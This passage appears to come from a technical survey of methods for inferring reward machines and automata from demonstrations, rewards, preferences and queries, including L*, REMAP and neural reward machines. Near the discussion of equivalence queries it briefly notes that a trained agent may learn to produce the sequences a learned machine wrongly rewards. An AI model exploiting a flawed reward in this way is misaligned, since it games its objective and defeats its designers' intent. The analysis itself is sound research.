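Suppose the current automaton requires the robot to avoid lava and recharge. In a demonstration, the robot slips into the water and then detours to a drying tile, which is surprising because a shorter route to the charger was available. The method therefore tentatively labels the shorter route as a failure. The next automaton has to reject "water, then recharge", and one simple way is to require drying off in between. Because these labels may be wrong, the program sometimes rejects a new example, and every ten rounds it returns to one of the best sets of examples it has found.

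The method can also use actions that carried some risk. If an action could have accidentally led to a different outcome, the demonstrator probably considered that outcome acceptable, so the method may relabel a path through it as a success.

The researchers ran two versions of the gridworld experiment. In one, the program already had the rules about lava and recharging and received a single unfinished demonstration. It found a probable automaton in fewer than six rounds. In the other, it had to learn the whole task from two complete demonstrations, neither labelled as a success. Its score improved sharply at around round 15, when it discovered that entering lava could never be put right. These are the running times, along with those of two simpler searches:

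| Search | Extra rule only | Whole task |
|---|---|---|
| Guided by surprise | 353 seconds | 542 seconds |
| Deviation points chosen at random | 464 seconds | 764 seconds |
| Automata listed from smallest to largest | 820 seconds | 617 seconds |

The guided search saved a modest amount of time on the whole task and also found better automata than the other searches. The researchers made all the searches easier by deleting blank tiles from the examples and reducing repeated colours to one, which makes the searches less likely to produce automata that count. The best automata contained the drying rule but differed from the intended automaton in ways that could not be detected on this map.

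A later paper, *L\*LM* (Vazquez-Chanlatte, Elmaaroufi and colleagues, 2024), repeated the whole-task experiment with and without a language model, Mixtral-8x7B, that read a description of the task and answered questions such as whether a certain sequence of colours was acceptable. Without the language model, the search never matched the true automaton's score before it ran out of rounds, a less favourable result than the earlier one. With it, many runs found exactly the right automaton, especially when the language model could answer "unsure" instead of guessing. The demonstrations were still necessary, because even when the description contained every rule, the search needed 5 to 15 rounds of analysing them to find a good automaton.

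### Automata with preferences

The methods so far need a model of the environment to calculate what a random or goal-directed agent would do. Baert, Leroux and Simoens (2024) took a simpler approach for robot arms in *Learning Task Specifications from Demonstrations as Probabilistic Automata*. They assume that positions which recur across demonstrations, such as a red block in a particular place, are subgoals. Their program finds these subgoals with a clustering algorithm and discards any that were already present at the start. It then represents each demonstration as a list of subgoals in the order the person completed them.

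Each state of the automaton represents a set of finished subgoals, which lets the program generalise to orders that nobody demonstrated. If one person completes four subgoals in the order a, b, c, d and another in the order b, a, d, c, both pass through the state "a and b finished", so the automaton also accepts a, b, d, c and b, a, c, d. Each transition out of a state gets a probability equal to the share of demonstrations reaching that state that took it. A robot can follow the most common route and switch to another if that one is blocked.

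From nine demonstrations, a robot arm learned to build two stacks of two blocks, a task with six permissible orders. When the yellow block was missing, the arm carried on with other subgoals. The method was also fast enough to handle tasks with twelve subgoals, whereas a general program for finding small automata timed out on tasks with more than three.

In exchange for this speed, an engineer has to choose which groups of measurements could define a subgoal, and the program records each subgoal only once per episode. The automaton therefore can't represent a patrol, or the drying rule, which requires detecting when a robot gets wet a second time.

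*Learning specifications for reactive synthesis with safety constraints* (Watanabe, Renninger and colleagues, 2026) presents a more general method that also learns transition probabilities. The program arranges the demonstrations in a tree, where those that begin the same way share a branch. It then merges points in the tree if what follows them is similar enough. Merging can create loops and new combinations, some of which may be dangerous even if every demonstration was safe. For example, an underwater robot shown visits to a shipwreck and a school of fish might learn a route across a coral reef.

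One way to add a safety rule is to learn the automaton first and then join the two with "and". Watanabe and colleagues confirm that this always produces a safe result, but it can distort the demonstrator's preferences. Suppose the learned automaton starts with two equally likely branches, and a trajectory is always safe on the first but only 10% likely to be safe on the second. Before the rule is applied, safe trajectories on the first branch are ten times as likely as those on the second. Deleting the unsafe transitions and rescaling the rest at each state makes the two groups equally likely.

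Their alternative attaches the state of the safety automaton to each point in the tree and merges two points only if these states match. If the demonstrations are safe, merging then cannot introduce an unsafe trajectory, so nothing has to be deleted afterwards. This qualifies the case for combining specifications, because "and" works less cleanly for automata that carry probabilities than for yes-or-no tests.

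### Unreliable records and unnamed events

All of these methods assume that the record of events is correct. Fahim, Lagoa and Meira-Góes (2026), in *Learning Linear Temporal Specifications from Demonstrations with Uncertainty*, allow for sensor faults and missing data. Their program receives traces labelled as good or bad and a limit k on how many entries in each trace may be wrong. It looks for the shortest formula that fits at least one possible correction of each trace, except for a permitted share of traces that it may fail to fit. With two events and three steps, a trace has six entries, so it has 7 possible versions for k = 1 and 22 for k = 2, counting the original. In their tests, the formulas were closer to the true ones than those from an existing method.

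Tolerating too many errors discards useful evidence, though. The records of a coffee delivery and an empty-handed walk to the office can differ in a single entry. If one is labelled good and the other bad, and the method allows for one wrong entry (k = 1), either record could be a faulty version of the other, so the pair provides little evidence about whether coffee matters.

*Active Reward Machine Inference From Raw State Trajectories* (Shehab, Aspeel and Ozay, 2026) presents a method that doesn't need named events. Its program learns the labelling function and the reward machine's transitions together, from the places an agent visits and how it behaves there. An existing method can then fill in the rewards. If an agent behaves differently in the same place after two different histories, its machine must be in different states. In the corridor, the agent goes left from S at the start but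 right from S after visiting C. The histories "S" and "S, C, S" must therefore lead to different machine states, which is possible only if C or the second visit to S changes the state. The program collects many such pairs and passes them to a solver, which looks for labels and transitions that make the two histories in every pair lead to different states.

In a four-by-four grid, the program inferred a machine for carrying items from a pickup point to a drop-off point while avoiding a danger zone, and another for patrolling four rooms in order. For the patrol, histories of up to nine steps produced 414 million pairs, taking up nearly 25 gigabytes. A second version of the program queries selected histories, choosing the pairs that split the remaining candidate machines most evenly. It needed about 292,000 pairs and half the time. In its better setting, it reached the correct answer in 29 of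 30 trials.

The result is correct only up to renaming. The program can group certain cells together and determine that visiting them advances the task, but a person has to look at the map to identify them as the pickup point. The program also needs an exact model of the environment and the exact probability of each of the demonstrator's actions after each history. Shehab and colleagues call the work a foundational step and suggest estimating those probabilities from recorded trajectories. That could take a great many demonstrations even on a sixteen-cell grid, because the number of possible histories grows exponentially with their length.

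## How much of the objective do demonstrations determine?

More demonstrations show more accurately how someone behaves, but two different objectives can produce the same behaviour, and then no number of demonstrations will distinguish them. An agent that stays in the same building may not need to distinguish them, because any objective that produces the right behaviour there will do. The difference matters a great deal if the agent moves to another building, or if an engineer wants to know what the demonstrator was trying to achieve.

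### Rewards that produce the same behaviour

Three changes to a Markovian reward never affect how it ranks policies in a given environment: multiplying it by a positive number, adding potential-based shaping, and moving reward between an action's possible outcomes without changing the action's expected reward. *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2022) proved that two rewards rank all policies in the same order if and only if some combination of these changes turns one into the other.

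How much a program can learn also depends on how the demonstrator chooses actions. Most methods assume one of three models:

- An optimal demonstrator takes only the best actions.
- A Boltzmann-rational demonstrator takes action a in state s with probability proportional to exp(βQ(s, a)), where Q(s, a) is the return from taking a and acting optimally afterwards. A higher β means fewer mistakes.
- A maximum-causal-entropy demonstrator, the kind that Vazquez-Chanlatte and Seshia assumed, maximises reward plus a bonus for acting randomly.

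Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, worked out what unlimited data from each demonstrator would reveal. The two noisy demonstrators determine the reward up to shaping and the movement of reward between outcomes. An optimal demonstrator reveals less. Suppose a care robot can bring one of three drinks, worth 3, 2 and 0 to the patient. An optimal demonstrator always brings the best one, which leaves the order of the other two unknown. A Boltzmann-rational demonstrator with β = 1 brings them about 70.5%, 26% and 3.5% of the time. These percentages reveal the differences in value, provided that the demonstrator's mistakes follow the assumed pattern.

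### When the environment changes

If the model of the demonstrator is right and the agent stays in the same environment, the ambiguity left by a noisy demonstrator is harmless, because every reward that fits ranks the policies correctly. A small example shows how this can fail elsewhere. A robot can carry coffee in an open cup, which it spills one time in ten, or in a flask, which always arrives but is worth only 0.5. The episode ends either way. Here are two rewards for the open cup:

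| | Coffee arrives | Coffee spills | Expected reward, 10% spills | Expected reward, 50% spills |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True reward | 1 | −1 | 0.8 | 0 |
| Alternative | 0 | 8 | 0.8 | 4 |

In the original building, both rewards are 0.3 higher for the cup than for the flask, so even a noisy demonstrator would behave identically under either. On a bumpier floor where half the cups spill, the true reward is higher for the flask, but the alternative is higher for the cup because it rewards spills.

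The discount factor causes a similar problem. Suppose a learned reward includes shaping terms γ₁Φ(s′) − Φ(s), but the agent discounts by γ₂ instead of γ₁. The terms no longer cancel, and each state the agent visits after the start adds a discounted (γ₁ − γ₂)Φ(s) to the return. Since Φ can be arbitrarily large, even a change from 0.90 to 0.91 can reverse the agent's preferences.

In *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Skalse and Abate (2024) proved that these failures are general. They measured the distance between rewards on a scale from 0 to 1, where a small distance means that optimising one reward instead of the other loses little reward. If the new environment has different transition probabilities, even in a single state, some rewards that fit the demonstrations equally well are the maximum distance apart in that environment. The same holds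 for any change in the discount factor, unless actions don't affect what happens next.

These are worst cases. A program biased toward simple reward functions would probably never choose one that assigns 8 to a spill. But that would be because of the bias, since the demonstrations do not rule that reward function out.

### A wrong model of the demonstrator

Real people do not follow any of the three models exactly. Suppose someone with a discount factor of 0.5 per step chooses between a biscuit now, worth 1, and a meal two steps later, worth 3. The meal's discounted value is 0.75, so the person takes the biscuit. A program that assumes an optimal demonstrator with a discount factor of 0.9 will infer that the meal is worth at most 1/0.81, or about 1.23. An agent that optimises such a reward with γ = 0.9 will also choose the biscuit, although the meal's discounted value under the true reward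 would be 2.43.

Skalse and Abate determined which errors each model tolerates. The optimal model tolerates none. The Boltzmann model still leads to the right optimal policy if the real demonstrator takes every action sometimes and the best action most often. But for the full ranking of policies to be right, the only error the Boltzmann model can have is a wrong β, and the only error the maximum-causal-entropy model can have is a wrong weight on randomness. None of the three models tolerates even a small error in the discount factor or the transition probabilities.

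Skalse and Abate also proved that a tiny change in the observed behaviour can lead to a large error in the inferred reward. The proof relies on rewards very close to zero everywhere, which they suggest excluding, and this makes the result less worrying.

A program can instead learn the demonstrator's habits from data. However, if it infers habits and reward together from behaviour by looking for the simplest joint explanation, some degenerate explanations will always fit (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2018).

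### Behaviour after each history

*Learning Reward Machines from Partially Observed Policies* (Shehab, Aspeel and Ozay, 2025) studies the same ambiguity for reward machines. The demonstrator knows the machine state and follows a maximum-causal-entropy policy on the product process. The learner knows the environment and which event occurs in each place, but sees neither the rewards nor the machine state.

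What the learner can observe is the prefix tree policy, π(a | s, σ), which gives the probability of each action a in place s after each possible sequence of events σ. Suppose the corridor agent has to deliver coffee over and over, and the event in the middle cell is called "plain". Part of its prefix tree policy looks like this:

| Place | Events so far | Usual move |
|---|---|---|
| S | plain | left |
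| S | plain, coffee, plain | right |
| S | plain, coffee, plain, office, plain | left |

Two reward machines are policy-equivalent in an environment if they lead to the same prefix tree policy there. Demonstrations in that environment can identify a machine only up to this equivalence. For a machine with one state, the definition reduces to the usual ambiguity of Markovian rewards. Reward machines therefore keep the uncertainty about reward values and add uncertainty about the transitions between states.

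### Finding the machine

As in the 2026 method described in the previous section, Shehab and colleagues start with pairs of histories after which the agent behaves differently in the same place. They encode these pairs for a satisfiability (SAT) solver, a program that looks for true-or-false values that meet a list of conditions. A variable b(i, k, j) is true if event k takes the machine from state i to state j. The conditions require each event to lead from each state to exactly one state, and the two histories in each pair to end in different states. Under an optional condition, repeating an event immediately has no further effect. The method tries a machine with one state, then two, and so on until the solver finds a solution.

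With two states, each of the corridor's three events can act on the machine in four ways, which makes 64 possible machines. The condition about repeated events rules out swapping the two states, so three ways per event and 27 machines remain. The table above then settles the matter:

1. The agent's move at S changes after it gets coffee. "Plain" therefore cannot send both states to the same place, so it must leave the state alone.
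2. For the same reason, "coffee" must take the machine from its starting state to the other one.
3. The agent's move changes back after a delivery, so "office" must return the machine to its starting state.

Only one machine is left. An ordinary inverse reinforcement learning method then finds rewards for its arrows.

Longer histories might reveal more differences, but Shehab and colleagues proved that histories of length |S| × u_max² are always enough. If the true machine and the learned one run side by side, with |S| places and at most u_max states per machine, there are at most |S| × u_max² combinations of place and machine states. Any history longer than that must repeat a combination, and cutting out the loop between the repeats gives a shorter history that ends in the same combination.

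The limit for the corridor is 12, although five events were enough. For a patrol of four rooms on a four-by-four grid it is 256, which is far too long to check exhaustively. In practice, the program can stop once all remaining solutions are the same machine with its states renamed. These are the results when it knew the exact prefix tree policy up to a given length:

| Task | Places or arrangements | Longest history | Distinguishable pairs | Machine found |
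|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patrol | 16 | 6 | 7,264 | Correct |
| Patrol with hallways | 9 | 9 | 241,435 | Correct |
| Stack blocks in three arrangements, in order | 60 | 9 | 31,656 | Correct |
| Stack blocks, avoiding one arrangement | 60 | 8 | 24,763 | Too small |

The solver took under three seconds for each. The hallways made the patrol harder to infer because the agent had to pass through them between rooms, so reaching every machine state required longer histories.

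### When success looks like failure

In the last task, the robot earned a reward of 1 at every step after stacking the blocks correctly. If it made the forbidden arrangement, it got 0.2 once and nothing after that. In both cases its later actions made no difference to its reward, so it moved at random. The program therefore merged success and failure into a single machine state. This does no harm in that environment, since the rewards on the arrows into the merged state can still differ, but the diagram would mislead anyone who read it as a description of the task.

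The program also could not identify a single machine from recorded demonstrations. With 1,000 simulated demonstrations, it narrowed the possibilities to two, not counting machines that differed only in the names of their states. In one of the two, making the forbidden arrangement after the first stage had no effect on the machine state. Even a million demonstrations did not rule out this machine. Ruling it out required data on what the robot did after making the forbidden arrangement and then returning to an earlier one. This sequence was rare because the robot moved at random after its mistake.

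Sometimes no number of demonstrations in an environment can determine the objective. Suppose one automaton for a coffee task returns to "no coffee yet" after a spill and another stays in "has coffee". They behave identically in a corridor where spills never happen. They also have the same number of states, so a preference for smaller automata does not help choose between them.

Suppose there is also a wet cell between S and O, where the agent spills its coffee half the time. With the machine that registers spills, the agent goes back for another cup after a spill, and its expected return is about 0.54 with γ = 0.9. With the other machine, it continues to the office with an empty cup and treats the task as complete, so its true expected return is only about 0.36.

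### Choosing which histories to check

The 2026 method for inferring machines from raw trajectories removes the assumption that the learner knows the events. Shehab and colleagues prove that histories up to the same length, |S| × u_max², are still enough. Their guarantee covers a program that checks every history up to that length, but not the active version, which checks only selected pairs.

The active version begins with short histories and a sample of the machines that fit them. For each pair of longer routes to the same place, it counts how many sampled machines predict the same machine state after both, to judge how evenly the pair splits the sample. If the split is even and the demonstrator acts differently after the two routes, the comparison eliminates half of the candidates. The program checks up to 250 such pairs, updates the candidates and moves on to routes one step longer.

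For the task of carrying items between two points, histories of three steps left more than 150,000 candidate machines, and the program kept 10,000 of them. When it compared 100 at a time, it found the right machine in all 15 trials using routes of at most 12 steps. A version that picked pairs at random had made no useful progress by 20 steps. For the patrol task, the program started with 1,152 candidates, only 36 of which are renamings of the correct answer. After 13 steps, random selection still left 378 candidates on average.

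Choosing routes well makes rare histories much easier to study, because the program can query them directly instead of waiting for them to occur. But it can query only routes that are possible in the environment, so if a corridor is always dry, no route through it will show what the machine does after a spill.

### Do automata transfer better?

A learned reward machine should transfer to new buildings because its arrows refer to events, so the same diagram applies wherever the detectors work. Shehab and colleagues also point out that their program finds the arrows without using the transition probabilities or assuming that the demonstrator is optimal. Errors in either can ruin a learned Markovian reward, but they don't change the diagram.

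Demonstrations can still leave the numbers on the arrows undetermined. If "delivered" and "spilled" are events, a reward machine can give 0 for "delivered" and 8 for "spilled", as the Markovian reward did earlier. Demonstrations from buildings with different rates of spilling would help determine the numbers, and Skalse and colleagues recommend combining data from several environments for this reason.

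A yes-or-no specification avoids the problem because it has no numbers that can vary. That probably explains much of its advantage in the lava example, where Vazquez-Chanlatte and colleagues compared a specification with a freely fitted reward. But the restriction is an assumption that the designers made in advance, and a Markovian reward with equally restricted values would benefit from it too.

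Automata have a practical advantage when more than one objective fits the demonstrations. The solver can list the automata that fit, and a person can compare them to see where they disagree, for example about the forbidden arrangement. The person can then choose one or arrange a demonstration that distinguishes between them. The Markovian rewards that fit a set of demonstrations form an infinite family, which is much harder to inspect. However, if the program also had to learn the events, someone has to identify those events before using the automaton elsewhere.

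Neither paper by Shehab and colleagues tests a learned machine in a new environment, so the case for better transfer rests mainly on these arguments. That case seems sound for transitions that occur in the demonstrations, but it gives no reason to trust the others.

### Imperfect demonstrators

Finding the machine's transitions requires only that the demonstrator's choices depend on the current location and the machine state. Someone who always takes a needlessly long route to the office still reveals that coffee matters. But a person who tires after the third delivery will also behave differently depending on what happened earlier, so the program may add a machine state for tiredness.

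Limited data cause a separate problem, because the program has to estimate the probability of each action from counts. Shehab and colleagues treat two histories as different only if their estimated action probabilities differ by more than chance would be likely to produce. With four actions and a 5% error limit, their formula requires about 51 visits to the same place after each history to detect a shift of 50 percentage points from one action to another. Detecting a shift of 10 points requires about 1,270 visits after each history.

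Some pairs will still be wrong, and one wrong pair can leave the solver with no solution. This happened with a simulated robot arm that had to touch three coloured targets in order. The researchers therefore had the solver satisfy as many of the conditions about pairs as possible, rather than all of them. From a million recordings, it found two candidate machines. It found the same two when the researchers used the true machine to remove the wrong pairs, which made up between 1.4% and 1.9% of all pairs.

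Saqur, Garg and Rudzicz (2022), in *Reward Learning using Structural Motifs in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, also learn an automaton first and then fit rewards to it. Their method learned four delivery and patrol tasks in the office gridworld, while two standard methods with Markovian rewards failed on all four. This is good evidence that the automaton's memory helps, but little evidence about whether the method tolerates mistakes, because the researchers had checked that the demonstrations were optimal.

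A test on real animals was less encouraging. Shehab and colleagues used 200 recordings of thirsty mice in a maze with 127 locations. The program inferred a plausible two-state machine, in which the mice first look for water and, after drinking, explore or go home. This agrees with earlier studies of the same mice. The rewards fitted much less well. They produced a policy at a distance of 2.66 from the observed behaviour, compared with 2.97 for a policy that chose actions uniformly at random.

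## How is an automaton inferred from rewards, preferences and questions?

Demonstrations provide no evidence about situations that never occur in them, such as a spill when the corridor was always dry. Rewards and answers to questions are more direct evidence. A reward shows whether a particular history counts as success, and a program can ask a person about a spill that has never happened. The methods in this section differ mainly in what the teacher must supply.

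### The smallest machine that fits the rewards

Suppose the agent sees the events and receives a numerical reward at each step, but doesn't know the rule behind the rewards. In *Joint Inference of Reward Machines and Policies for Reinforcement Learning* (Xu, Gavran and colleagues, 2019), the agent learns the rule and the policy together. It starts with a guess at the reward machine and trains on it with counterfactual updates. After each episode, the algorithm compares the machine's predicted rewards with those the agent received. If they differ, it stores the trace and its rewards as a counterexample, then looks for the smallest machine that agrees with every counterexample so far.

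A SAT solver can do this search, much as it did for demonstrations, starting with a one-state machine and adding states until it finds a solution. The constraints now come from the rewards, because each reward the machine predicts must match the one received. Extra variables record the machine's state after each stored sequence of events.

Here are three episodes from the corridor:

| Moves | Trace | Rewards |
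|---|---|---|
| left, right, right | {coffee}, { }, {office} | 0, 0, 1 |
| right, right, right | {office}, {office}, {office} | 0, 0, 0 |
| right, left, right | {office}, { }, {office} | 0, 0, 0 |

Let the initial guess be a one-state machine that always pays 0. The search then goes as follows:

1. The delivery contradicts this guess. One state is still enough, because a machine that pays 1 for every office event fits the only counterexample.
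2. The agent pushes against the office wall without coffee and gets nothing. No one-state machine can pay both 0 and 1 for the same event, so the program moves on to two states. Of the 64 possible sets of transitions, 16 fit. In half of these, coffee changes the machine state. In the other half, coffee does nothing and a step into the middle cell changes it instead. Suppose the solver returns one of the latter.
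3. The agent visits the office, steps back to the middle and returns. The machine predicts a reward of 1 for the last step, but the agent gets 0. In every two-state machine that fits all three episodes, coffee changes the state and an empty step does not.

The episodes leave one relevant transition undetermined, because a further coffee event might send the machine from "has coffee" back to "no coffee yet". The moves left, left, right, right would settle this, but an agent with only three moves per episode could not make all four.

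Xu and colleagues prove that the method converges to an optimal policy if episodes are long enough. Each counterexample rules out the current guess. The true machine fits every counterexample, so the guess never needs more states than the true machine has, and the program can make only finitely many wrong guesses. The proof requires episodes of at least 2^(|S|+1) × (n + 1) − 1 steps, where |S| is the number of environment states and n the number of machine states. This minimum is 47 steps for the corridor with a two-state machine, and more than 10³³ for an office gridworld with 108 cells. In practice, 1,000 steps were enough in the office.

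Finding the smallest machine is NP-complete, so the solver may take too long on large problems. The experiments instead used a faster heuristic that merges points in a tree of traces, much as Watanabe and colleagues' program does, as long as the result fits the rewards. This gives up the guarantee, but the agents still learned well. In a driving task, the car had to stop for exactly one time step at each intersection on ordinary roads and never on priority roads. The agent found an optimal policy within 100,000 steps, while two other methods were still getting almost no reward after two million. One of those methods gave the agent a memory bit for each event that recorded whether the event had ever happened. That was not enough, because a car that has stopped before may not have stopped at this intersection.

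All of this assumes that the reward signal is correct. The method turns a hidden rule into a readable one, but if the signal gives a reward for delivering an empty cup, the learned machine will too.

### Noisy rewards

Exact matching fails when rewards vary. If the same delivery yields a reward of 0.93 one day and 1.04 the next, no ordinary reward machine can predict both. If the traces differ slightly, a machine may fit them, but only by adding states to account for the noise.

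*Reinforcement Learning with Stochastic Reward Machines* instead gives each transition a probability distribution over rewards. The engineer supplies a bound ε on the noise, and a machine fits the traces if every reward in them is within ε of the expected reward for its transition. With ε = 0.1, a single transition with an expected reward of 1 fits both deliveries. When a new trace contradicts the machine, the program first tries to adjust the expected rewards, and searches for new transitions only if that fails.

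The paper tests this on a mining task, where the agent must fetch equipment, dig up gold or platinum and sell it at fluctuating prices. The agent learned the best policy faster than one that replayed each surprising episode 20 times and averaged the rewards. In a farming task where the same episode rarely happened twice, the averaging method stopped making progress while it waited for repeats. The exact method of Xu and colleagues timed out on both tasks. Without noise, all three methods did about equally well.

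The inferred machine depends heavily on the noise bound ε. With ε = 0.5 in the corridor, an expected reward of 0.5 for every office event is consistent with observed rewards of both 0 and 1. A one-state machine then fits all the observations, and the objective no longer depends on coffee. The paper rules this out by assuming that the noise is never large enough to hide a difference between two expected rewards. This assumption is reasonable for a sensor with a known tolerance, but harder to justify if the rewards are people's ratings.

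*Joint Learning of Reward Machines and Policies in Environments with Partially Known Semantics* (2022) extends the same loop to uncertain event labels. *Learning Reward Machines for Partially Observable Reinforcement Learning* learns machines that help an agent act when part of the state is hidden.

### Asking questions with L*

In 1987, Dana Angluin published L*, an algorithm that learns an automaton from a teacher's answers to two kinds of question. For a membership query, the teacher gives the correct output for a sequence of events. For an equivalence query, the teacher says whether a proposed automaton is correct and, if it isn't, must supply a counterexample, a sequence for which the automaton gives the wrong output.

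Two histories can share a state if every continuation gives the same output after both. L* can't check every continuation, so it keeps a table with histories as rows and a few continuations as columns. It treats histories with identical rows as the same state until it finds a continuation that gives different outputs after them.

For the coffee task, let the output be 1 if a delivery has happened and 0 otherwise, and leave out empty steps. L* can then proceed like this:

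1. It asks about the empty history, "coffee" and "office". The answer is 0 each time, so it proposes a one-state automaton that always outputs 0.
2. The teacher rejects the automaton and gives the counterexample "coffee, office".
3. L* adds "coffee" and "coffee, office" as rows. So far, "coffee" looks the same as the empty history, but a visit to the office gives 1 after "coffee" and 0 after the empty history. The table is therefore inconsistent, and L* adds "office" as a column.
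4. The table now contains three different rows. L* proposes an automaton with three states, and the teacher accepts it.

This is part of the final table:

| History | Output now | Output after "office" | State |
|---|---|---|---|
| nothing | 0 | 0 | no coffee yet |
| coffee | 0 | 1 | has coffee |
| coffee, office | 1 | 1 | done |
| office | 0 | 0 | no coffee yet |
| coffee, coffee | 0 | 1 | has coffee |

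The last two rows supply transitions. An office visit without coffee doesn't change the state, and neither does a second coffee, which settles the question the three episodes left open. L* also requires the table to be closed, meaning that extending any main history by one event produces a row that matches the row of a main history. If the new row matches none of them, the transition has no destination state, so L* adds the new history as another state.

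This run takes 11 membership queries and two equivalence queries. In general, the number of queries grows only polynomially with the number of states and the length of the counterexamples. The program avoids the hard search through machines because it can choose the traces it learns from.

To learn a reward machine, the program queries the rewards for a sequence. Rens and Raskin let the agent answer these membership queries by acting. It returns to the start, tries to bring about the requested sequence and records the rewards. This works only if someone can reset the environment and the environment allows the sequence. A human teacher could also answer hypothetical questions, but would have to assign a number to each sequence.

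In *Active Finite Reward Automaton Inference and Reinforcement Learning Using Queries and Counterexamples*, Xu, Wu and colleagues (2020) train the agent with two sets of value estimates. One set guides it towards the sequences that L* queries, and the other towards reward under the current automaton. They report that their method reached an optimal policy at least 88.8% faster than any of three other methods, including a SAT-based version of the 2019 method.

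### Comparisons instead of numbers

People often find it easier to compare two things than to score them. *Automata Learning from Preference and Equivalence Queries* (Hsiung, Biswas and Chaudhuri, 2023) therefore replaces membership queries with comparisons. Its algorithm, REMAP, presents two sequences and receives an answer saying which has the higher output, or that the outputs are equal.

REMAP fills the L* table with variables instead of numbers. Suppose the teacher judges "nothing", "coffee" and "office" equal, and "coffee, office" better than all of them. REMAP writes x for the three equal outputs and y for the better one, and records that y > x. It can then compare rows of variables as L* compares rows of numbers, so it finds the same states and transitions. A constraint solver then picks numbers that respect the order from a list shared by the program and the teacher. If the list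 is 0 and 1, then x = 0 and y = 1. When REMAP proposes a wrong machine, the teacher gives a counterexample with its correct numerical output, so the method still needs some numerical answers.

Hsiung and colleagues prove that REMAP finds the smallest correct automaton after at most n + v − 1 equivalence queries, where n is the number of states and v is the number of possible outputs. For the coffee task, this limit is four. The number of comparisons grows at most in proportion to mn² ln(mn²), where m is the length of the longest counterexample.

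In tests on 14 tasks from the office and Minecraft-like gridworlds, with 100 runs per task, REMAP always found the right machine when the teacher answered equivalence queries exactly, as the theory guarantees. It needed about 0.21 × N ln N comparisons, where N is the number of different sequences in the table. For 1,000 sequences, that would be about 1,460 comparisons. This is modestly more than the 1,000 membership queries L* would need, and also more than the 100 to 1,000 comparisons per task that Kim and colleagues used to train a reward model.

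The teacher in these tests was a program that knew the true machine and always gave consistent answers. A person will sometimes make mistakes, and one mistaken "equal" would merge two unknowns that should differ. REMAP has no step for separating them again. Hsiung and colleagues leave the handling of inconsistent answers to future work.

People may also misunderstand the question. In these tests, the output of a sequence is the reward for its last step, so the teacher has to compare those rewards rather than the whole sequences. Someone might reasonably prefer "coffee" to "nothing" because getting coffee is progress. If the possible outputs are 0, 0.5 and 1, REMAP could then learn a machine that gives a reward of 0.5 for every step on which the agent has coffee. With γ = 0.9, the best policy would be never to deliver the coffee, because keeping it forever would earn a return of 5, counting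 from the pickup, while delivering it straight away would earn 1.76.

### Who could answer an equivalence query?

To answer an equivalence query exactly, the teacher must know whether the proposed machine gives the correct output for infinitely many sequences. The simulated teacher in the REMAP tests could do this by comparing the proposed machine with the true one, but a person who already had the true machine would not need to learn it. Rens and Raskin say that exact answers are usually impossible in practice and suggest using a finite set of test sequences instead. Such a set can be complete if the engineer knows an upper limit on the number of states.

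REMAP can also check its proposed machines on random samples of sequences. To be 95% sure that the final machine is wrong about at most 1% of sequences, the teacher has to check 369 sequences for the first machine that REMAP proposes and 993 for the tenth. In the experiments, the chance of finding exactly the right machine approached 1 as the samples got larger. This is a lot of checking for a human teacher, who also has to give the correct numerical answer for every error found.

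The 1% is also relative to the distribution of the samples. The experiments used sequences of random length with each event chosen uniformly at random. A trained agent produces very different sequences, and it may learn to produce the few that the machine wrongly rewards.

The most practical option is probably to let the agent act and treat any unexpected reward as a counterexample. This needs a reward signal but no human teacher, and it tests the automaton only on what the agent does. If the reward has to come from people's judgements, someone still has to check a sample of behaviour, which may miss important cases.

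### Learning the events as well

The methods above all need named events and detectors, but the method in *Detecting Hidden Triggers* (Hyde and Santos, 2024) does not. It receives only the agent's states, actions and rewards, and looks for conflicts, which are identical steps with different rewards. In the corridor, for example, the step from S to O earns a different reward with coffee than without it. When two steps conflict, the reward machine must have been in a different state for each.

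The program resolves the conflicts with integer linear programming, which finds whole numbers that satisfy a set of linear constraints. For each recorded step, 0-or-1 variables encode the machine states where it starts and ends. Every episode must begin in the same machine state, and each step must start where the previous one ended. If the same environment step occurs twice from the same machine state, it must lead to the same next machine state and give the same reward. The program starts with two machine states and adds more until a solution exists. It favors machines with few transitions between different states. The steps that cause these transitions are the "hidden triggers".

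A trigger can also depend on the reward received, so when one uncertain reward determines a later one, the earlier reward can serve as memory. Hyde and Santos used the method to learn hidden reward functions in the office gridworld and in a new environment called Breakfastworld.

The method relies on seeing exactly the same step more than once, so it suits small worlds with discrete states. Two camera images of the same room are rarely identical. Neural reward machines can handle images because they replace the event detector with a neural network. As Dewidar and Umili (2025), in *Fully Learnable Neural Reward Machines*, explain, the original version from 2024 assumed that the machine was known and learned only the detector. The network looks at an observation and gives a probability for each possible symbol, which plays the part of an event. The machine then updates a probability for each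 of its states instead of moving to a single one:

q̃ₜ = Σⱼ p̃ₜ(j) q̃ₜ₋₁Tⱼ.

Here p̃ₜ(j) is the probability of symbol j at time t, q̃ is the vector of state probabilities, and Tⱼ is a table showing where symbol j leads from each state. Suppose the network assigns probability 0.8 to an image showing a coffee pickup and 0.2 to nothing having happened. The machine is then in "has coffee" with probability 0.8. If the agent is certain to reach the office next, the model predicts a reward of 1 with probability 0.8. When the reward arrives, training adjusts the network to make the coffee symbol more likely for that image, so nobody has to label it.

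The 2025 version also learns the tables Tⱼ and the reward for each state. At first, a symbol may lead to several states with different probabilities. Lowering the temperature concentrates the probability on the highest-scoring state. If three next states have scores of 2, 1 and 0, their probabilities are 67%, 24% and 9% at a temperature of 1, but the first gets over 99% at 0.2. At low temperatures, the model behaves almost like an ordinary automaton.

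Dewidar and Umili tested the model on navigation tasks in which the agent saw either its coordinates or an image of the grid. Over five runs per task, agents with the learned machine generally earned more reward during training than agents with recurrent networks. The gap was largest when the task included items to avoid, perhaps because violations brought immediate penalties. Allowing 30 machine states instead of 5 made little difference. However, the researchers gave the model the correct number of symbols, which would usually be unknown.

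### What becomes of the labels?

Learned events make an automaton much harder to read. An arrow labelled "coffee" means the same thing to everyone who trusts the coffee detector, whereas a learned event is a move between two places on a particular map. In the corridor, "moving from S to C" and "moving from C back to S" explain the rewards equally well, since the agent always does both before it reaches the office with coffee. In a building where the coffee room has another exit, a robot could get coffee and deliver it without ever making the second move.

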